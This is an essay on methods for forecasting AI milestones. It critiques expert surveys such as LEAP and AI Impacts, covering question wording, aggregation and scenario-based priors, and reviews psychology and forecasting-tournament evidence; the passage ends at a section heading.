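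Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run roughly monthly surveys about AI through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three. At least one of these was completed by 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 *superforecasters*, generalist forecasters with top records in earlier tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

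Experts who answer long surveys may differ from those who ignore them. About 28% of the respondents in LEAP's expert group had ties to effective altruism, a movement to direct resources to where they do the most good, compared with 14% of the people invited. Staff of the top AI laboratories were underrepresented, making up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, and their main results barely changed.

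Most LEAP questions ask experts for their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts of a number that someone can look up later, such as the best score on a mathematics benchmark. One question in the first survey instead described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software work | AI handles about half of eight-hour jobs | AI handles almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer does better |
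| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Rapid advances, but improvements rather than revolutions | Years of work done in days, weeks or months |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that a mainstream publisher would accept and edit as usual | Novels of Pulitzer Prize standard |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

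The scenarios concern what AI can do, whether or not people use it. A capability counts only if a system can perform the task about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional could in 2025.

Each scenario contains so many details that it is almost certain to be false if read strictly. Murphy and colleagues avoid this problem by asking which scenario *best matches* the state of AI. Someone can judge any possible world to be closest to one of the three, so the options cover every outcome. But this makes the outer categories very broad. "Slow" covers both a world that only just matches the description and one in which AI has hardly improved since 2025, and a milestone could be likely in the first world and almost impossible in the second.

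### What the 23% measured

The survey asked experts to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, rather than how probable each scenario was. The institute plans to settle the question by polling the panel in December 2030. On average, the experts predicted 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

In the first release, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that a vote share is not a probability. If an election forecast gives Joe Biden 55% of the vote, his chance of winning could be 70% or 90%, and you can't tell which from the vote share alone.

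In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, the pseudonymous writer titotal (2025) worked out how much the difference could matter. In an example close to titotal's, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance and thinks that 86% of panelists will choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% will choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.23 × 86% + 0.77 × 20%, or 35%. The institute scores answers by their squared error, so the expert's best answer is 35%.

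The calculation also works backwards. An expert who has the same expectations about the panel and predicts a 23% share gives rapid progress only about a 5% chance. The predicted share is sure to equal the expert's own probability only if the expert expects the panel to be unanimous and right.

Respondents may also have answered different questions. The scenarios and their conditions run to about three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. titotal thinks many others probably did too. The average may therefore mix vote shares and ordinary probabilities in unknown proportions.

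The institute accepted the correction. The revised paper states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. But the institute defended asking about the panel, because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a poll gives the institute a result to score forecasts against. Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, added that the format can separate a stubborn panelist's own views from what that panelist expects the group to say.

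titotal replied that one number can't do this. A predicted 50% could come from someone who trusts the panel and is unsure about AI, or from someone who expects the panelists to answer at random. The better design, in titotal's view, is to ask directly for the probability of each scenario and then add questions about the panel that the institute can score. Both sides agree that the paper's other findings stand. But a forecaster building a scenario prior needs precisely the number that the question failed to collect, and should not use 0.23 as a weight.

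Bouchard also complained that the slow scenario includes too much progress. It has household robots, for example, while the median Metaculus forecast for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032. Placing so much progress at the bottom of the scale could push people's answers upwards. One of the LEAP authors replied that "best matching" covers slower worlds too, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. This addresses the logic but not the possible effect on people's answers, which researchers could measure only by testing a second version of the question. A fourth scenario with little progress beyond 2025 would also have made the slow category narrower and more useful for forecasting milestones.

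By spring 2026, LEAP was asking about AGI in a form closer to a usable prior. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. The institute can settle the question with a poll. The median expert put the probability at 80%. If it happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

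The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the milestone doesn't happen this century. Including that chance lowers the probability by 2050 from 50% to 40% (0.8 × 50%), and the probability by 2065 from 75% to 60%. The overall median is therefore in the late 2050s, but only roughly, because these figures are medians of separate answers. The resulting distribution is a mixture of two scenarios, and in one of them the milestone doesn't arrive before the closing date.

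The same survey has another example of how low the probability of the most likely outcome can be. On a scale of AI's impact on society by 2040, the experts gave the highest probability, 35% on average, to the level of electricity or the car. They therefore thought some other level was more likely than not.

### Forecasts inside a scenario

The terms $F_i(t)$ in the mixture are *conditional forecasts*, which give the chance of an outcome if something else happens first. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of how a Democratic election win would change the chances of a stock market crash. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, and Alexander lists conditional forecasts first among what remains to be tested. They are hard to score because only one of the prize's three scenarios can happen, so two of the three conditional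 forecasts will never be tested.

The most thorough use of scenarios in this way is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. It reused LEAP's scenarios but asked respondents for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each one the best match. On average, the economists gave 38.6% to slow, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid progress. The superforecasters gave rapid progress the lowest probability of any group, 12.6%.

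Respondents then forecast the economy four times, once taking everything into account and once for each of the three scenarios, assuming it had come true. On some questions, they also gave 10th and 90th percentiles for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario. The survey took eight hours on average, while the median expert in LEAP spent 44 minutes on each of its first three surveys.

The extra work let Karger and colleagues check that each person's scenario weights summed to one and that their overall forecast was consistent with their conditional ones. They invited people who failed a check to revise their answers, and the revisions changed the combined forecasts very little. Anyone who builds a scenario prior can use the same checks. If an expert's overall forecast lies outside the range of their conditional forecasts, at least one of the numbers isn't what the expert believes.

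The economists' median forecast for the share of American adults who will be working or looking for work in 2050 was 58.3% overall, 59.2% with slow progress and 55.0% with rapid progress. With the economists' average weights, the mixture formula gives 58.3% if the forecast for the moderate scenario is about 58.5%. That lies between the slow and rapid forecasts, so the group's answers are reasonably consistent, although the formula strictly applies to averages and these forecasts are medians.

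Moving another 10 points of weight into the rapid scenario would lower the overall forecast by only about 0.4 percentage points. The range within the rapid scenario is far wider, with the economists' combined distribution running from just below 45% at the 10th percentile to just below 65% at the 90th. Most of the uncertainty would therefore remain even if we learned that AI progress had been rapid.

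Karger and colleagues found the same pattern when they broke down the disagreement among experts. For long-run economic outcomes, it came mostly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy ($F_i$), and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would improve ($w_i$). This may not hold for AI milestones. LEAP's scenarios describe what AI can do, so choosing one nearly answers a question about a benchmark, and disagreement about the weights $w_i$ should matter more.

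The gap between two conditional forecasts also doesn't isolate the effect of AI progress, because a world with rapid progress would probably differ from a slow one in other ways, such as how much companies invest. This isn't a problem for a scenario prior, since the formula uses only the probability of the milestone in each world, whatever the reason for it.

Conditional forecasts can even reveal something about unstated weights. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a later LEAP survey that asked about an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the overall figure as 2%.

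The overall forecast is a mixture of the scenario forecasts, so it has to lie between the lowest and the highest, and it does. If moderate progress is at least as dangerous as slow progress, the weight on rapid progress can be at most (2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 25%. The forecasts for 2030, which are 0.08% under slow progress, 1% under rapid progress and 0.3% overall, give a limit of 24%. Both limits are close to the disputed 23%, but they are based on medians of very small probabilities, so we can't use them to determine what the panelists meant in 2025.

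### Combining several experts

The mixture formula can also combine different experts' forecasts. For questions that experts answer with percentiles, Murphy and colleagues fit a distribution to each expert's answers and then average the distributions. The median expert forecast was that generative AI will assist 18% of American work hours in 2030, and the middle half of the combined distribution runs from 7.3% to 34.6%. About 53% of the variance comes from the experts' own uncertainty and 47% from disagreement between them.

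The formula is the same, but the weights mean different things. Scenario weights are probabilities of mutually exclusive events, so the laws of probability require the weighted average. Expert weights are a choice, and Murphy and colleagues note that averaging well-calibrated forecasts can produce a badly calibrated one. The average tends to be too cautious. If several experts have different good reasons to think an event likely, those reasons together may justify more confidence than any one expert has, but the average can't exceed the highest forecast.

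It is also better to compute each expert's mixture before combining the experts' forecasts, because people who find a scenario likely may also give the event a higher chance within it. Suppose one expert gives the fast scenario a weight of 40% and a 90% chance of a winner within it, while another gives it 10% and 30%. The scenario contributes 36 percentage points to the first expert's forecast and 3 to the second's, for an average of 19.5. Averaging the weights and the chances separately gives 25% and 60%, which multiply to only 15 points.

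### When scenarios share steps

A short list of exclusive scenarios works for the prize but becomes awkward when there are several routes to a milestone. Suppose the self-checking fix has a 16% chance of producing a winning system within three years, and a much larger training run has a 15% chance. Both could succeed, so the chance that at least one does is lower than their sum of 31%. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.84 × 0.85, or 29%. A list of exclusive scenarios would need separate entries for "both", "only the fix", "only the larger run" and "neither". With ten such yes-or-no developments, it would need 1,024 entries.

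Gruetzemacher (2019), in *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, argues that a date alone is a poor forecast of *transformative AI*, meaning AI that could dramatically reshape social structures or people's quality of life. Human-level AI might come from a single algorithm or a combination of parts, so a forecasting method has to accommodate several possible paths. Gruetzemacher calls techniques that do this *scenario mapping* and proposes a new one, *judgmental distillation mapping*, which merges many kinds of forecast into a map of technologies with probabilistic timelines.

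A map of the prize would show each development once, with arrows to whatever it makes possible. If both routes depend on cheaper chips, a delay in chips lowers the chances of both, so the routes are not independent and the calculation above would be wrong. This can be hard to see in a list of separate stories, because each story lists cheaper chips as its own step.

A map also lets the forecaster use different methods for different steps. Chip prices have a long record, so extrapolation may suit them, while an expert probably has to estimate the chance that a fix works on hard problems. Gruetzemacher wants the framework to combine statistical and judgmental forecasts in this way, and to use each finished map for planning and for the next round of forecasting. Early steps also resolve before the milestone does, so the forecaster can check those predictions first.

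The drawback is that experts have to answer many questions. If a development has two possible causes, an expert has to estimate how likely it is in four cases: both causes have happened, only the first has, only the second has, or neither has. With five causes there are 32 cases, unless the forecaster assumes that some of the causes act independently.

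## How the method of asking changes the answer

To build a scenario prior for the prize, a forecaster has to ask somebody who knows the field a dozen or so questions, and the wording affects the answers enough to matter. In the longest-running series of surveys of AI researchers, two questions that should get nearly the same answer have produced median dates between 69 and 104 years apart.

### A year or a probability

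AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which invites people who have published at leading AI venues. It has had four editions, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported answers to the first edition from 352 researchers, 21% of those contacted. The survey took about 12 minutes to complete.

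AI Impacts asks about timing in two ways, and each respondent sees only one. In the *fixed-years* form, respondents give the probability that AI will reach a milestone within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. In the *fixed-probabilities* form, they give the number of years until that probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Both forms give points on the same curve of probability over time. Someone who thinks there is an even chance within 20 years should answer "50%" when asked about 20 years in the first form, and "20 years" when asked about 50% in the second.

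Respondents don't behave like this. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers to the 2023 edition, which had 2,778 respondents. The medians were as follows.

| Question | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every job |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
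| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (jobs) | 50% | 10% |

In the "every task" column, people asked to name a year put a 50% chance 20 years away. People asked for a probability gave 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only for 40 years, so changing the form of the question doubled the estimated wait.

The effect also appears in narrower questions, such as when AI will be able to do the job of a retail salesperson. Respondents asked for the probability by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Among those asked for the year when the probability would reach 50%, 2043 was at the 85th percentile, so most of them expected it much earlier. Grace and colleagues found a similar effect in all their timing questions in 2016 and in their pilot studies. They found no clear guidance on which form leads to more accurate predictions,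 so they averaged the two.

The cause of the gap is unknown. People may be reluctant to write "900" when asked for a number of years, but can easily write "0" when asked for a probability. The dates listed in the fixed-years form may also suggest what range is sensible. Either effect would produce later forecasts in that form, so the survey answers can't distinguish between them.

The researcher who expects the prize to have a winner "in two years" has answered something like a fixed-probabilities question, without stating the probability. The statistical baselines of 21% and 25% are answers to a fixed-years question. Some of the gap between the researcher's forecast and the baselines could come from this difference alone. If a forecaster asked the researcher for the chance of a winner within three years, the answer might be lower than the two-year date suggests.

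### Every task or every job

The table's two columns reflect a second difference in wording. *High-level machine intelligence* means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Full automation of labor* means that, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the whole job better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions include an instruction to think about feasibility, not adoption.

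In every edition of the survey with published dates, respondents put full automation of occupations much later than high-level machine intelligence. It should come no later, or only shortly after, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one complicated task, and machines that can do every task can do every job, or nearly every job.

| Edition | Respondents | 50% chance, every task | 50% chance, every job | Gap in years |
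|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

In AI Impacts' preliminary report, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, the first date given for the 2022 survey was 2059. The 2024 edition had 1,580 respondents. The headline of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought", but the 2023 answers are the ones someone has analyzed in detail.

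In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, the wording of the question changed the forecast date more than any respondent characteristic they measured. The largest difference between groups was regional. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, while those from North America expected it in 74. That 44-year gap drew a lot of attention, but asking about jobs instead of tasks changed the forecast by 77 years.

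Even the direction in which forecasts shift depends on the question's wording. From 2016 to 2022, researchers' forecasts barely changed on the tasks question, but on the jobs question their forecast for full automation moved 26 years later. In 2023 the tasks forecast moved 13 years earlier and the jobs forecast 48 years earlier, although that survey also recruited from six publication venues, where the previous one had used two.

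The tasks question includes an extra assumption, that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, but this can't explain much of the gap between the two groups' answers. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the 2023 results, the chance of full automation reaches 20% in 2051, when the chance of machines doing every task is already above 50%. If machines doing every task implies full automation, the assumption reconciles the two figures only if respondents thought that science had at most a 40% chance of avoiding a major disruption before 2051. Hardly anyone who publishes at machine-learning conferences seems likely to believe that.

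The order of the questions is a more likely explanation. Before the question about all jobs, respondents gave dates for particular ones, including truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher. In 2016 the median forecast for when machines could replace AI researchers was between 80 and 124 years away, depending on the region. Someone who has just written down a number like that would find it hard to give an earlier date for *all* jobs. The people who answered the tasks question had no such example in front of them, and their combined forecast was that machines would do every task, presumably including AI research, in 45 years, decades sooner than the forecast for AI researchers alone.

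This suggests that many people didn't consider all tasks when they read "every task". The later date isn't necessarily the better forecast, because thinking about a hard case just beforehand could also lead people to give a date that is too late.

Articles that report the survey's dates mostly give only one of the two. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Of the seven that reported either date, six gave only the tasks date and one gave both. People who report both can still misunderstand the definitions. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the instruction about feasibility told respondents to ignore deployment.

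A dated, checkable milestone such as the prize avoids the worst of this, but the interviewer still has to ask about the milestone itself. LEAP asked how panelists would vote in 2030, which can be checked, but the answer still gave readers the wrong quantity.

### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts calculated the 2047 date from thousands of questionnaires by turning each person's three answers into a complete curve and then averaging the curves. Both steps involve choices, and Adamczewski tested how much each one matters.

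The first step uses a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable parameters, so a curve can pass exactly through two of a person's points but generally not three. The original analysis used the curve with the smallest squared error in probability. When no curve fit all three points, this method tended to fit two closely and the third poorly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The difference is only about 10 percentage points, but the curve's odds are hundreds of times higher than the respondent's.

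Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor in this way. One remedy is to measure the error with a *log loss*, which heavily penalises a slip from 90% to 99.98%. The other is to use a more flexible curve that passes through all three points. Both represent the individuals better but make little difference to the combined forecast, because most of the original fits were acceptable and averaging hides the rest. An analyst who only wants the group's date can therefore ignore the problem, but one who wants to score individual experts needs a good fit, because otherwise the curve would be scored in place of what the expert believed.

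The method of averaging across people changes the numbers most. Suppose five researchers give the prize a 2%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 90% chance of being won within three years. The mean is 33% and the median is 10%. The *geometric mean of odds*, which is the fifth root of the five odds multiplied together, gives a probability of 22%. An analyst could therefore put the group's forecast above both statistical baselines, between them or far below them, without changing anybody's answer.

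The third method, the geometric mean of odds, reacts strongly to extreme forecasts. For two forecasts of 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%. If the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. This sensitivity is attractive if the person who says 0.1% has a reason for it, but it also means that a single forecast of 0% forces the result to zero. In the 2023 survey, some respondents' curves are at or indistinguishable from 0 or 1 for nearly every year, so Adamczewski couldn't use the method without first capping the extreme answers, and the choice of cap largely determines the result.

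Averaging years works worse than averaging probabilities. When respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of full automation, a few enormous answers raised the mean to about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. That leaves two options: the mean of probabilities, which AI Impacts uses, and the median, which gives the same curve whether it is taken over probabilities or years.

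| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every job, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The first two rows are Adamczewski's reconstruction of the published method. The reconstruction's median date for jobs is six years earlier than the published 2116. The last row is Adamczewski's preferred version, which combines three changes. It pools the two wordings with equal weight, takes the median, and uses the flexible curves, which hardly affect the result.

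The mean probability of full automation doesn't reach 80% until 2843 because opinion is split. For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents gives probabilities near zero and another gives probabilities near one. The mean can't get that high until enough of the doubters' probabilities have risen, which takes centuries for some of them. The median doesn't depend on how far the doubters are from everyone else. It stays low until about half the respondents have moved to high probabilities and then rises quickly, which makes the group look more confident about the date than the mean does.

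Adamczewski chose the median mostly for convenience, and has "very low" confidence that it improves on the mean. One argument for using the mean in a scenario prior is that the same mixture formula combines the scenarios. If two camps of experts hold different views of the world, and the forecaster doesn't know which camp is right, a weighted average of their curves expresses that uncertainty, whereas the median discards the smaller camp's view. But a 12-minute survey will contain some careless answers, and a few of 100% are enough to raise the mean probabilities for early years.

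Publishing a combined curve without the spread of individual answers is less defensible. AI Impacts drew a 95% confidence band around its curve, but the band shows how precisely the survey estimated the mean, and it is narrow because there were thousands of respondents. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart. In the combined version, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. Adamczewski notes that part of the spread comes from the different wordings, so a purist might say that expert opinion on the question is unstable or undefined, rather than that experts disagree.

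Pooling the answers about tasks and jobs gives a combined median of 2073. The objection to pooling has merit, because the two answers contradict each other and a compromise between them would be a strange prior. But using the combined median does at least stop people from quoting whichever date suits them.

### What a story does to a probability

Respondents who gave "every task" an earlier date than "every job" rated the more demanding claim as more probable. This error is closely related to the *conjunction fallacy*, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In experiments with stories, people judged two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, even though that is impossible.

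Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is a short description of Linda, who studied philosophy, is outspoken, and as a student cared deeply about discrimination. About 85% of one group ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first statement can't be more probable than the second, even though it sounds more like Linda.

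A second experiment is closer to AI forecasting. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned attendees at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

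The researcher's account of the prize has the same structure. People who hear only "Two laboratories fix the self-checking problem next year, and one of their systems passes the year after" may well give it a higher probability than others give "Some system passes within three years", because the longer version includes a cause. Multiplying the chances of the steps, as the forecaster did to get the fast scenario's weight of about 20%, protects against this, because a product of probabilities can't exceed any of them. It works only if the expert gives the steps one by one before settling on a number for the whole.

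Splitting an event into alternatives causes a different problem. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description $A$ has some amount of support $s(A)$ in a person's mind, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of $A$ rather than $B$ is

$$P(A,B)=\frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$$

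The important assumption is that spelling out the parts of a description increases its support. If $A$ consists of $A_1$ and $A_2$, which can't both happen, then the support $s(A)$ is at most $s(A_1)+s(A_2)$, and usually less.

In one experiment, students estimated the share of American deaths that had natural causes. Those asked about "natural causes" as a single category said 58% on average. Others answered the same question with the category split into three, and their estimates for heart disease (22%), cancer (18%) and other natural causes (33%) add up to 73%.

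For the prize, suppose an expert's support is 3 for "a winner within three years" and 7 for "no winner", so the judged probability of a winner is 30%. The interviewer then describes the same event as a winner that uses the self-checking fix, a much larger training run, or some other method. If these have support of 2, 1.5 and 1.5, the total is 5, and the probability rises to 5/12, or 42%. Next the interviewer also lists reasons there might be no winner, such as the fix failing on hard problems, the laboratories losing interest, or the test containing an obstacle that nobody has noticed. If "no winner" then has support of 10, the probability falls to 5/15, or 33%.

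People who write scenarios about AI usually focus on how something could happen. By this theory, a prior built from several detailed routes to a milestone and a single line for "it doesn't happen" will be higher than the one the same expert would give if the interviewer covered both outcomes in equal detail.

The effect persists when the weights must sum to one, because "none of these" has no details and so gets too little weight. In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a list of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers deleted several common reasons, people should have moved all of that probability to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. The forecaster's 50% for "none of these" on the prize would surprise most people who had just read two vivid stories about a fix, but it may still be the right order of magnitude.

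Unpacking can make estimates more or less accurate. A list can remind people of real possibilities they had forgotten. More than 90% of American deaths have natural causes, so the list that raised the students' estimate from 58% to 73% brought it closer to the truth. But a similar list of unnatural causes raised their estimate for those deaths from 32% to 53%, which was further from the truth. The experiments show that estimates depend on the list, but learning whether scenario thinking helps or hurts accuracy requires comparing forecasts with events.

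### A randomised test of scenario training

The best such comparison comes from a tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, sponsored from 2011. Five university groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for world events, and one ran experiments as part of its entry. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the first two years.

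In the first year, 2,246 people took part, including 653 who traded on prediction markets, which the paper leaves aside. Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned the other 1,593 to one of nine groups of about 177 each. A third of them got no training, a third scenario training and a third probability training. Within each third, some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see the distribution of the crowd's forecasts, and some worked in teams of up to 25 on a shared website.

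Each kind of training was one session of about 45 minutes at the start of the year. Scenario training taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change, writing incoherent scenarios, and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than one. Probability training taught people to look for reference classes, average the estimates of existing models, polls and expert panels, extend trends in continuous quantities, and watch for overconfidence and neglect of base rates. In the terms used for the prize, scenario training taught people to build a careful scenario prior, and probability training taught them to build a statistical baseline and adjust it.

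Participants then forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The table shows their average Brier scores, which measure squared error. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and always forecasting 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

| Group and training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
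| Alone, scenario training | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Saw crowd, no training | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Saw crowd, scenario training | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Saw crowd, probability training | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Team, scenario training | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

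Forecasters with scenario training were more accurate than those with no training (p < .001), and forecasters with probability training were more accurate than those with scenario training (p = .026). Participants chose which questions to answer, so for these tests Mellers and colleagues compared each forecast with others on the same question. The main results also held under two other scoring rules.

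The paper doesn't discuss at length how the effect of training changed over time. Averaged over the three working arrangements, scenario training lowered the first-week score by 0.04 compared with no training, and probability training lowered it by just under 0.06. In the middle two weeks, scenario training made almost no difference, while probability training still lowered the score by 0.04. Scenario training therefore seems to have helped mainly with the opening forecast, which serves as the prior. This evidence is only suggestive, because these are simple averages of rounded scores and cover only questions that stayed open for at least a month.

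One possible explanation is that thinking through several futures stops people from committing to the first one that comes to mind. This would help most when there is little news. Later, anyone who follows the news would know roughly which future is under way, but the habit of checking reference classes and averaging estimates would still help.

This evidence has serious limits when applied to AI milestones. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and none for more than 418, while the prize runs for three years. They concerned elections, conflicts and treaties, for which base rates are often easy to find. The participants were educated volunteers rather than specialists with a theory about the subject. The scenario module also contained a good deal of probability. It told people to avoid incoherent scenarios and to make their numbers add up, so their results are weak evidence about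 an expert who writes a narrative and then picks a date.

Mellers and colleagues also had no separate group for people with both scenario and probability training, the combination most relevant to a forecaster who uses both scenarios and base rates. In the second year they dropped scenario training and kept probability training, which had been more effective and again beat no training. They randomly assigned people who had already received scenario training to probability training or to none, but the published comparison counts them with everyone else in those groups. So the evidence on scenario training comes from one season and 85 questions.

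Probability training can also worsen scores when an unlikely event happens, even though it is usually right to expect that nothing will. One question asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started from a base rate of roughly 20% and lowered it as the months went by. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged a score of 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

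### Handing people a finished scenario

Training people to write scenarios is different from giving them scenarios someone else wrote, and most readers of stories about AI are in the second situation. Three experiments bear on this, none of them about AI.

Paul Goodwin, Sinan Gönül and Dilek Önkal tested the simplest business use of scenarios in *When Providing Optimistic and Pessimistic Scenarios Can Be Detrimental to Judgmental Demand Forecasts and Production Decisions* (2019). They gave participants optimistic and pessimistic scenarios to go with demand forecasts. At least in some conditions, the scenarios made the forecasts and decisions worse, although one might have expected a best case and a worst case to cancel out or to remind people how uncertain demand is.

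In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2015), Shardul Phadnis and colleagues asked practitioners to judge long-range investments before and after working with scenarios. The experts' confidence didn't rise or fall overall. Their support for an investment rose if it would do well in the scenario they had just considered and fell if it would do badly, and after several scenarios they leaned towards more flexible options. Planners intend scenarios to have this effect, but it is a warning for forecasters, because the experts changed their judgments without learning anything about how likely each scenario was.

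In *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis* (2022), Lilian Wicke and colleagues had 40 Turkish students write scenarios for the six months after a Turkish ban on Syrian refugees. The researchers didn't ask for forecasts, but the scenarios contained them, and about 45% turned out to be correct. Whether 45% is good depends on how bold the claims were, so it should be compared with a baseline for the same claims rather than with a coin toss. The more useful lesson is that researchers can extract checkable claims from a narrative after it is written, and that many of them will be wrong even if the narrative reads well.

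These results are compatible with what Mellers and colleagues found. Their participants came up with several futures of their own, following instructions about coherence, and then gave probabilities that were later scored against what happened. In the business experiment, people were given extreme scenarios that someone else had written. The studies differ in subject, participants and measure of success, so I wouldn't conclude much more from them, but an interviewer has no good reason to show an expert a finished scenario before asking for an estimate.

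### Asking about the prize

An interviewer guided by this evidence would first ask only for the chance that some system passes the foundation's test within one year, three years and ten years. This fixed-years form suits a milestone with a deadline, and anyone can score the answers without first fitting a curve, though the form isn't known to be more accurate. With a large enough panel, the interviewer could give half the experts the other form and publish both results. If the results differ by a factor of two, as they did for machines doing every task, readers should know that before they treat either as the experts' opinion.

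Next, the expert sees the 40 earlier challenges, before anybody mentions the two laboratories, and writes down a first estimate while looking at the count. The expert then sets out the scenarios, including at least as many ways for the prize to stay unclaimed as ways to win it, and estimates the steps one at a time. The tournament didn't test this order, so the case for it rests on the content of the better training module and on how easily a good story makes people neglect a count.

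The expert now has two numbers for the same event, say 25% given directly and 40% computed from the parts. The interviewer should ask what accounts for the difference, rather than average the two or assume that the computed figure is better because it took more work. If writing the scenarios reminded the expert of a laboratory that the first estimate had left out, that estimate should go up. If the expert can't name anything new, the extra 15 points probably come from the act of listing the scenarios.

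There is a strong case for letting experts talk to each other when several are consulted. In the tournament's first year, people in teams did better than people who could only see the crowd's forecasts, who did better than people who saw no other forecasts. The statistical evidence for both differences was stronger than for the difference between the two kinds of training. Team members who commented more also tended to be more accurate. However, the teams had some extra instruction in how to criticise each other's evidence, so their advantage can't be attributed to discussion alone. Each expert should still record a private estimate first, so that the analyst can see how far the discussion moved it.

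The analyst keeps every individual answer and chooses between the mean and the median before seeing any of them. For the five researchers who gave 2%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 90%, the panel's official forecast would be 33% using the mean and 10% using the median. An analyst who chose after seeing the answers could be influenced by which forecast they preferred.

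## Updating scenario probabilities on new evidence

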